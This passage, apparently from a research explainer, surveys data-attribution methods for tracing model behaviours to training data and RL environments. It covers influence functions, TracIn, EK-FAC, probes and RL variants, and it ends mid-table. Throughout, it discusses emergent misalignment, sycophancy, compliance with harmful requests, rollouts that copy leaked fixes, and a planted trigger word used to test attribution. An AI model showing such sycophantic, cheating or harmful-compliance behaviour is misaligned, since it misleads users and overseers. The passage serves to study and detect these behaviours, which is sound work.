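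Some labs might replace RL with supervised fine-tuning on good rollouts, which is cheaper and easier to run. Raoof and colleagues ranked 95 sources of tasks this way. SWE-Smith, a set of software bugs, came first, but it came sixth of eight when they used RL. The RL runs started from a model that had already learned from SWE-Smith rollouts, so it had less left to gain from them. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but labs also fine-tune before RL, so they should expect the same kind of reversal.

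### Extrapolating from a curve

A scaling curve uses several small runs to predict a larger one. An earlier study, ScaleRL, fitted such curves to the amount of compute under one fixed recipe. He and colleagues fitted them to the amount of each kind of data, using

$$-\log p = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $D$ is the number of environments (or tasks, or rollouts per task), and $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of that data removes. A larger $\alpha$ means that adding data helps more. For environments in math and coding, $\alpha$ was 0.41. On that curve, the 256th environment adds about 1/130 as much as the eighth.

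The curves can help buyers decide what sort of environment to buy. $\alpha$ was 0.44 for a new "world" (such as a repository or app the model hasn't trained on), 0.28 for a new structure within the same world (such as different tools or a different grader), and 0.07 for new content within the same structure (such as another issue in the same repository). Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the removable error, while doubling the content removes about 5%. A tenth repository from a supplier is probably worth more than a tenfold increase in the number of issues from its first.

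He and colleagues tested their recommended split of the budget at a scale they hadn't used for fitting, and it made training up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of generating more rollouts. They are confident in the order of the exponents but not in their exact values, which varied between models and domains. The curves also treat all new worlds alike, so a lab can't use them to tell which of two repositories is better. A lab could fit separate curves with and without a particular environment, but each point would include the seed noise described above, and extrapolation would amplify it.

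### Checks before training

The tests that take the least compute need no training. A lab can use a model's pass rate to judge whether GRPO will get both successes and failures to learn from. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to models saved at different points in pretraining and found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

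This support is weaker than it sounds because the comparison was between models trained on the same math problems, whereas a buyer wants to compare environments for one model. It also predicts the final score, but an environment's value is the improvement in score. Bansal and colleagues' 4B model started and finished higher than their 1B model but didn't gain more from RL. RL also failed on some seeds at some early checkpoints, which they left out of the main results.

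A very low starting score is more informative. When Raoof and colleagues applied RL to Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it first, its average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.6, while a fine-tuned version's score rose from 15.1 to 21.7. A lab can reasonably reject an environment that its model almost never solves, at least until the model improves.

Programs can also check whether an environment starts, whether a known solution earns the reward, and whether a broken solution doesn't. These checks catch faults that would waste a whole training run, but they don't rank the environments that pass. All eight of Raoof and colleagues' sources gave the model something it could learn, yet the results differed by 7.6 points.

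Scores that estimate the quality of tasks have a mixed record, and they have mostly been tested in fine-tuning. Raoof and colleagues found that keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average of 17.4, compared with 14.1 for a random choice. They take this as a sign that harder tasks teach more. But keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random choice, at 16.0, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected training examples whose reasoning showed signs of checking and correcting itself, and predicted in advance a gain of more than 2 points over a random selection. The gain was 0.5 points, far less than the 7.7-point spread among their three identical runs.

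## Can influence functions estimate a contribution without retraining?

An influence function uses gradients from a single trained model to estimate how that model would differ if some of its training data had counted slightly more or less. If the estimates were accurate, a lab could value forty environments without extra training runs. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and since 2017 researchers have applied it to neural networks, mostly with fixed datasets. In those tests it can find bad examples that differ from the rest of the data, but it does poorly when many examples each contribute a little to a behavior.

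### Giving one example slightly more weight

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard derivation. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new best weights $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i, \theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

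As $\epsilon$ rises from zero, the second term pushes on the weights, and they move until the first term cancels the push. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the rate at which the first term changes as the weights move. Differentiating the equation at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

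The minus sign means that the weights move toward a lower loss on $z$. The inverse Hessian sets how far they move in each direction. They move further where the loss is flat and barely move where it curves sharply, because a large step there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

The last step is to ask how a behavior score $\phi$, such as a measure of honesty, changes as the weights move. By the chain rule,

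$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the influence of $z$ on the behavior. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence times $-1/n$.

For example, suppose the model is a single number fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is half the squared distance. The best fit is the mean, 5, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the data point 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so its influence on the fitted number is +4. The formula predicts that removing this point would lower the fit by 4/3, to 3.67, but the actual fit without it is the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3. The formula underestimates the change because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in the point's weight to its full removal. With 1,000 data points instead of three, the prediction would be wrong by only about 0.1% of the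 effect.

The formula also needs a behavior score with a gradient, and a judge's verdict on a written answer doesn't have one. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, solved this as GRPO does. They sampled ten answers to each test question, had a judge model score them, and subtracted the question's mean score from each score. They then weighted the gradient of each answer's probability by the result. This contrasts good and bad answers to the same question, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, mostly cancel.

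### What the formula approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. In 2021 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that influence estimates for neural networks were fragile, and that their accuracy depended on details such as network depth and regularization strength.

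In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that some of the apparent errors came from comparing the estimates with the wrong experiment. In a neural network, the formula poorly approximates retraining from scratch without an example. It is much better at approximating what happens when one starts from the finished model, reduces the example's weight, and lets the model adjust under a penalty for moving away from its current weights and predictions. But a lab that wants to know what would have happened without an environment needs the result of retraining, which these small adjustments to the finished model may not resemble.

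### Cheaper versions

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries and is too large to store or invert. Practical methods replace it with a smaller approximation.

EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues used on large language models in 2023, treats each layer separately. It approximates the layer's block of the Hessian using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC then re-estimates how sharply the loss curves in each of the directions these matrices define.

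TracIn, from 2020, drops the Hessian altogether. It takes checkpoints saved during training and adds up gradient products, weighted by the learning rate $\eta_c$ at each checkpoint:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla\phi(\theta_c)^\top\,\nabla L(z, \theta_c)$$

In-Run Data Shapley adds up the same kind of product, but at every training step. TracIn doesn't account for how later training might amplify or erase a step's effect.

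TRAK, from 2023, shrinks each gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix in this smaller space is easy to invert. TRAK averages its scores over several trained models because the scores from one model are noisy.

These choices may matter less than one would expect from the formulas. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with a variant of TracIn that uses only the last checkpoint and measures the angle between randomly projected gradients. EK-FAC was only slightly better at choosing data to filter.

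### Following the training run step by step

Unrolling avoids the assumption of a unique minimum by following the actual run. Removing example $z$ from the update at step $s$ shifts the weights slightly, and each later update passes the shift on in altered form. With plain gradient descent over $T$ steps, the effect on the behavior score is approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

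Multiplying by the product in brackets converts the shift at step $s$ into the shift that remains at the end of training. In a direction where the loss curves upward, each later step shrinks the shift a little, so training can gradually undo an early example's effect.

However, developers of language models mostly use the AdamW optimizer and rarely use plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the formula for AdamW and compares both versions' predictions with the real effect of leaving an example out of one update and repeating the rest of the run. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and real effects.

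| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The right formula roughly doubles the correlation on both models, but it still explains little for Llama at the highest learning rate. In smaller networks, Deng and colleagues found that errors also accumulate with the number of remaining training steps. An environment used early in training would therefore be harder to value than one used at the end.

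*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates a behavior score through the entire training procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect, and says that computing such a gradient takes about as much compute as training itself. One gradient covers every training example, so a lab with forty environments would need roughly the compute of one extra training run per behavior, compared with forty retrained models for leave-one-out. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied such gradients to models of up to 2 billion parameters. This required first modifying the training procedure so that small changes to the data had smooth, predictable effects, and a lab may not want to modify its main run in this way.

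These results suggest that the fragility reported in 2021 came partly from poor approximations. At least on small models and with enough compute, researchers can now estimate the effect of a small change to fixed training data quite well, but removing an environment isn't a small change.

### Adding up the scores of a group

Influence scores are additive, so an environment's score is the sum of its rollouts' scores. This sum gives the exact effect of a tiny change in the whole environment's weight, but it can badly misestimate the effect of removing the environment, even if every rollout's score is nearly right.

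Suppose one weight in a model controls its skill with files and another controls its skill with spreadsheets. Each training example pulls the relevant weight toward 1, and a regularization penalty pulls it toward 0 with the strength of one example. With $k$ examples, the weight settles at $k/(k+1)$. The training mixture has one file environment and two spreadsheet environments, each with nine examples.

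| What is removed | Sum of influence scores | Real drop in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| One file example | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| The file environment | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| One spreadsheet environment | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Both spreadsheet environments | 0.050 | 0.947 |

The score for one file example is about right, but the nine scores add up to only a tenth of the file environment's real effect, because each example matters more once the others are removed. The summed scores also rank the environments incorrectly. The file environment's total is nearly twice that of the two spreadsheet environments combined, yet removing those two does slightly more damage than removing the file environment.

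Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters with real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss does have a unique minimum, on five datasets that included spam emails and hospital records. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Most were groups of similar examples, chosen so that removing the group would change the model a lot. The summed scores usually understated the real effect, often by a wide margin, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

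Koh and colleagues couldn't fully explain this success. They constructed cases in which the summed score and a close approximation of the real effect had opposite signs, and others in which the two hardly correlated. Summed scores underestimate the effect most when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. They would therefore be most unfair to a supplier whose environment is the only one teaching a skill.

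One case study by Koh and colleagues is close to the problem of paying suppliers. Crowdworkers had written the examples for a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, and the study estimated each worker's effect on test performance. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the real effects. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict that worker's effect, so paying by the example would have been a poor way to reward useful work. Workers who improved results on some genres of text also worsened them on others, and a single value per worker would have hidden these differences.

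In language models, whole examples may also be the wrong unit to score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others on toxic text in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then scored individual tokens, corrected for common words and other false positives, and penalized about 2% of the tokens during training, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. A long rollout in a coding environment could have the same problem, since it may contain a few cheating commands among thousands of harmless tokens.

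### Finding bad examples that stand out

Several groups have tested whether attribution can find the data that causes emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can appear after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples. They scored the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and measured the behavior again.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated test questions from less than 5% to about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

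The scores were informative across their whole range. Models trained only on the most influential tenth of the data had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Part of this may reflect how well the examples taught the narrow task itself, since the model trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad career advice.

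Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. When all the training data was bad advice, WildGuard was less useful than influence scores. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. When half the data was good advice, filtering by WildGuard worked about as well as filtering by EK-FAC influence scores. Influence scores were therefore most useful for distinguishing between examples that all looked bad.

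Scores from one model were only partly useful for another. OLMo's own scores generally worked better for OLMo than scores from Qwen or Llama models did. Rankings from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. A supplier therefore couldn't assume that an environment's score on a public model would match its score on a customer's private model.

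Rosser and Lee's test in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* was less favorable to influence functions. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
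| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad examples than the method based on changes in activations but left twice as much misalignment, so it evidently missed the examples that contributed most to it. EK-FAC also did barely better than chance here, though it had matched the harmfulness classifier in a similar half-and-half test by Paulo and colleagues. The results may therefore depend heavily on how the method is set up. A judge that only reads the data worked best when good and bad examples looked different.

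Kowal and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and calculated each example's influence on the activation along that direction instead of on particular answers. They tested this on two models with four datasets, each half bad and half harmless. The paper reports that the method, Concept Influence, beat standard influence functions in every setting, although the abstract calls the two comparable. A still simpler method was sometimes better for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). It calculates

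$$\mathbf{v}^\top\left[\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\right]$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for the trait, $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activation, $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. A large value means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer.

The simplest version leaves out $y'$. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence functions. Training on the 5% it selected from a collection of human-written conversations raised the model's conversation score from 38 to 67, as much as training on the full set did. The "evil" score rose to only 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full set. But the simple methods became unreliable when the training data looked nothing like the behavior, such as when math mistakes made a model more "evil".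 A safety team is most likely to need attribution in a case like this, because it wouldn't think to look at the math data.

The most encouraging result involves a harmful behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that the earlier version refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the two models' answers, then looked for training pairs in which the activations for the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

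Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, cut the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%. With this many pairs removed, the probe did better than a gradient-based method and a language-model judge. Once the probe existed, scoring the dataset with it cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for the gradient-based method and \$500 for the judge. The top-ranked pairs were easy to recognize because the preferred answer in each complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

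Twenty language models had written the answers, so Xiao and Aranguri could also remove data by source. Leaving out the answers from the four worst models cut the behavior by 84%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to attributing a behavior to an environment. It worked better than removing individual pairs, although it may also have removed more data.

### Behavior that no single example shows

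In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied Goodfire's method to OLMo-3-7B, a newer model in the same family, and got a very different result. They asked the model factual questions and, when it answered correctly, pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model changed its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

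None of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs showed this behavior. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was asking for information the model had left out. A judge model rated the preferred answers as no more agreeable to the user's views than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs the probe ranked highest didn't reduce the sycophancy. A random 75,000 pairs from the part of the data most responsible were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model.

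Blank and colleagues did find the cause, by changing how the answers were generated. In that part of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The trained model's sycophancy rate was 35% with these labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. The trained model had apparently picked up a difference between the writers that was too faint to see in any one pair of answers.

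The stage of training most responsible for sycophancy also varies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several open models through training and found that most of their sycophancy came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often added little. Blank and colleagues saw this too in another model, Tülu-3-8B, whose sycophancy fell slightly during its original preference training. But when they replaced the answers with ones from the same large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. The two papers also use different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

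Rosser and Lee found that many ordinary chatbot habits were just as hard to trace. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors that became more common, including presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, probes, activations or a judge. For almost every behavior, this reduced the behavior no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents used wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less.

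Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Filtering reduced refusals, and adding the top-ranked documents to a dataset of coding problems restored them. The other behaviors appeared to some degree even when the model trained on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned these behaviors earlier as part of an assistant-like character, and that almost any chat data elicits the whole character. If so, the behaviors can't be attributed to any particular example, because any of thousands of others would have had the same effect.

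### Scoring a whole environment

A summed score may still be useful when a filtering experiment fails. Suppose an environment has 10,000 rollouts, each of which raises the honesty score by 0.0002 points, for a total of 2. If each influence score has a random error of 0.01 points, fifty times the real effect, a ranking of the rollouts would be close to random. But if the errors are independent, most of them cancel in the sum, which would be 2 points with an error of about 1. An environment-level score could therefore detect an effect too diffuse for filtering to find. But a bias that all the scores share wouldn't cancel. If every score were 0.0002 points too high, the environment's estimated value would double.

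Redundancy is harder to deal with, and more data or better gradients wouldn't fix it. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, a random 5% of the bad advice produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. If the data were divided into twenty such slices, removing any one would change almost nothing, although together they raised the misalignment rate by more than 40 points. An influence function estimates how quickly behavior changes with the amount of data, measured at the full dataset. Where a little more or less data makes almost no difference, the correct estimate is close to zero. For the same reason, even a perfect influence function could give the preference data in Blank and colleagues' sycophancy study a score near zero, although that data raised the sycophancy rate by 20 points.

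An RL environment could have this kind of diffuse effect through its grader. A grader that gives slightly higher scores to confident or agreeable answers affects every rollout, just as the choice of writers affected every preference pair. The safety team could read the most suspicious rollouts and find nothing wrong. It would do better to change the grader and retrain, or to remove the whole environment, because the successful interventions on diffuse behavior changed a feature shared by a large body of data.

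A coding repository that leaks the real fix is a more promising case. Rollouts that copy the fix differ visibly from honest ones, much as the harmful pairs did in Goodfire's experiment, so attribution scores could help a safety team decide which rollouts to read and filter. The same scores would be a poor basis for paying the supplier of an honesty environment. If several other environments also teach honesty, that environment's summed score could be close to zero even if it helped make the model honest. These experiments also used fixed datasets, whereas a model in RL generates its own rollouts.

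## Do influence estimates hold up when the model generates its own training data?

Since 2025, several groups have adapted influence estimates to reinforcement learning, usually to identify rollouts that hurt training. Discarding those rollouts often speeds up training. But valuing an environment requires predicting how the finished model would differ without it, and a score can help improve the next update without predicting that. Only one of these studies planted a behavior with a known cause in a language model, and in that study, ranking by gradient size alone did about as well as the established methods.

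### Scoring the latest batch of data

A rollout affects the finished model partly by changing which rollouts the model generates later. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided this problem by studying one round of training at a time. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the agent will get. An action's advantage is the estimated amount by which it beats that prediction. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with records, each containing an action, the situation in which the agent took it, and its estimated advantage. The agent then updates its weights on that buffer. Within the round the data is fixed, so a version of TracIn works:

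$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j)^\top\,\nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is a record, $L$ is the objective that PPO tries to raise, and the sum runs over the updates that used $z_i$. The target $f$ can be the log-probability of one action in one situation. To study performance in general, Hu and colleagues used

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\bigr]$$

which rises when actions $a$ with a positive estimated advantage $\hat{A}$ become more likely in situation $s$. They took the actions and advantages from the same buffer they were scoring, so a negative score mostly means that a record pulls against the rest of the buffer.

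In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole, many of the lowest-scoring records were misleading because they gave a bad move a positive advantage or a good move a negative one. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by continuing the game many times from the same positions.

They then discarded some of the negative-scoring records in every round. Across six games and control tasks, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training. These results use the best of several discard rates, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. Discarding records at random did worse than discarding none, so the choice of records mattered. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, discarding about half the data cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

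Discarding every negative record was often worse than discarding only some of them. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the influences of separate records don't simply add up. They also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a score of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular change from removing the record.

### Following an effect into later rounds

A record that looks harmful within its own round can turn out to be useful. Liu and colleagues found examples of this in a lunar landing simulation while developing *RL-IF*. They also found that scores from a single round tended to overrate records from late in an episode. If language models behave the same way, such scores would give too much credit to the last steps of a long coding rollout and too little to the early steps, such as reading the repository.

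Their estimator follows the shift in the weights, $\Delta$, that results from removing one record. In each later round, update $j$ changes the shift as follows:

$$\Delta_j = \Bigl(I - \frac{\eta}{b} H_j\Bigr)\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0, \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla \ell(x)\,\nabla \log P(x)^\top$$

The first term is the one used in unrolling, where $H_j$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the $b$ records in the batch. The second term is new and reweights each record's gradient, because a shifted agent would collect some records more often and others less often. In this term, $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of the round, when the agent collects its data, and $P(x)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$. The influence is the final shift multiplied by the gradient of the target. One backward pass through the training history gives the scores for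 all records.

When the later rollouts were held fixed, these estimates closely tracked the real effects of removing single records, and their accuracy declined only slowly over five rounds. In the harder tests, the retrained agent collected its own later data. The table gives the correlations between estimated and real effects.

| Task | Records removed | TracIn | *RL-IF* without the second term | Full *RL-IF* |
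|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | One | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Ant (robot) | 4,096 at random | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 4,096 at random | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The second term made no difference for the robots but seems to have helped in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times as high and the loss much flatter. Removing a record there could therefore shift the agent further and change more of its later data. The improvement is uncertain because the two lower FrozenLake correlations have standard errors of about 0.16.

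The robot tests come closest to removing an environment, since 4,096 records is as many as the agent normally collected in a round. Liu and colleagues removed 100 subsets and retrained 32 times for each, and the correlations were still low. This may be partly because random subsets of one task resemble each other, so their real effects differ little and chance accounts for much of the variation. Whole environments differ more, which should make them easier to rank, but errors have more time to build up in a full run than in these two-round tests.

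Liu and colleagues also built a filter from the version without the second term. The filter trains for up to five rounds, scores the records, returns to the starting weights and trains again without the worst records. On average over six tasks, it needed a little over 40% less data than standard PPO, compared with about a third less for Hu and colleagues' filter. Scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer, and on two of the six tasks the filter took longer overall than standard training. Because the second pass replays the recorded rollouts, its success doesn't test whether the scores predict what would happen if the agent collected new data.

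### Filtering a language model's rollouts

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied a similar filter to language models learning to reason. They scored each rollout by multiplying its gradient by the gradient for imitating a set of human-written solutions, then discarded rollouts with negative scores and gave the higher-scoring ones more weight. They tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using math, physics and everyday reasoning problems. With this method, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 68.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 55.7% under ordinary PPO. They report significant gains in 36 of 45 comparisons. In tests on the smallest model, discarding half the rollouts at random did worse than the filter.

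The significance tests probably overstate how significant the results are. The error bars come from five runs of each trained model, apparently not from five separate trainings, so they leave out variation between training seeds. The filter also uses human-written solutions at every update, which ordinary PPO doesn't. Some of the gain may come from these solutions, and adding them to ordinary PPO training would show how much.

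The scores did correlate with the quality of the reasoning. Among Llama's math rollouts with correct answers, GPT-4o labeled 27% of those with negative scores as skipping essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. A safety team might use such scores to find rollouts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. But the target was a set of careful written solutions, so the scores may partly reflect how closely a rollout matches their style.

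Shu and colleagues chose PPO because one rollout's effect is harder to isolate in GRPO. If one of eight attempts at a task passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failing attempt gets about −0.38. Without the passing attempt, the other seven rewards would all be equal, so the whole group would drop out of the update. The passing attempt's own gradient doesn't include this effect on the other seven. Environments are easier to value than rollouts in this respect, because removing a whole environment takes out complete groups and leaves the advantages in all other groups unchanged.

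A filter can even improve training without any target behavior. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compared each rollout's gradient $g_j$ with the average gradient of its batch of $b$ rollouts:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_i g_i^\top g_j = \frac{1}{b}\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \neq j} g_i^\top g_j$$

They discarded rollouts with negative scores. The first term on the right is the squared size of the rollout's own gradient, which is never negative, so a rollout with a large enough gradient is kept even if it conflicts with all the others. This term made up most of the score in their GRPO experiment on GSM8K. They also tested a version without it.

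On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% with the first version and 54.2% with the second, compared with 48.3% under ordinary GRPO. These results cover five seeds, with standard deviations of 1.4 points or less. Discarding 5% of rollouts at random gave 52.1%, more than half of the first version's gain, but discarding 10% at random gave 45.1%, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points. The random filters are an imperfect comparison because, unlike the new filters, they removed a fixed share of rollouts. On AIME 2024, a harder math test, the second version scored 13.3%, ordinary GRPO 10.6% and the first version 9.2%. Each AIME score comes from a single training run and 30 problems.

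The GSM8K result is good evidence that Jia and colleagues' filter helps GRPO in that setting, but the filter's scores would be a poor measure of an environment's worth. They rest on the assumption that most of the batch points in a useful direction. In a batch dominated by coding tasks, rollouts from a small honesty environment could get low scores only because they teach something different. If most rollouts in a batch copied leaked answers, the filter could discard the honest ones.

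### A planted behavior with a known cause

Faster training doesn't show that a method has found the cause of a particular behavior. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this more directly by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model first trained on 10 examples of this for 200 supervised steps, then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Attribution methods had to find the rollouts that got the bonus, roughly 1,400 to 1,500 out of 16,000.

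Testing any method first requires knowing that these rollouts caused the behavior. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, where the bonus was available throughout training, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share on any seed. This is convincing evidence that the bonus contributed to the behavior, but it wasn't the only cause. On the first seed, the model still produced the word on 65% of the prompts after the removal, because it had already learned the association in the supervised stage.

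The first test used one gradient per training step, so all 16 rollouts in a step shared a score. For a run with N bonus rollouts, the table shows how many of the N top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target behavior | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient, with no target | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
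| Best possible with one score per step | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

Ranking by similarity to the target did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size did equally well without any information about the behavior. Two other established methods, including a simplified TRAK, performed about as well. A ranking modeled on Hu and colleagues' approach found none of the rollouts because it used only recent data and the bonus had ended after step 200.

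Gradient size works here because GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ. The bonus made rewards differ in more groups during the early steps, which made the gradients larger. Gradient size therefore indicated when the model was learning, but not what. Among the early steps that changed the weights, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. With only one score per step, no method could have done much better.

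Nautiyal then scored single rollouts. The logs hadn't kept the original text, so this test used new rollouts from the model saved at step 100. The task was also easier, because a score only had to rank a rollout containing "QZXBT" above one from the same group without it. By then, 82% to 93% of rollouts contained the word, so the model gave low probability to those without it. Ranking rollouts by the probability the model assigned to their text did at least as well as any of the gradient methods tested.

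After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed. The figures below are the probability that each score ranks such a pair correctly, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
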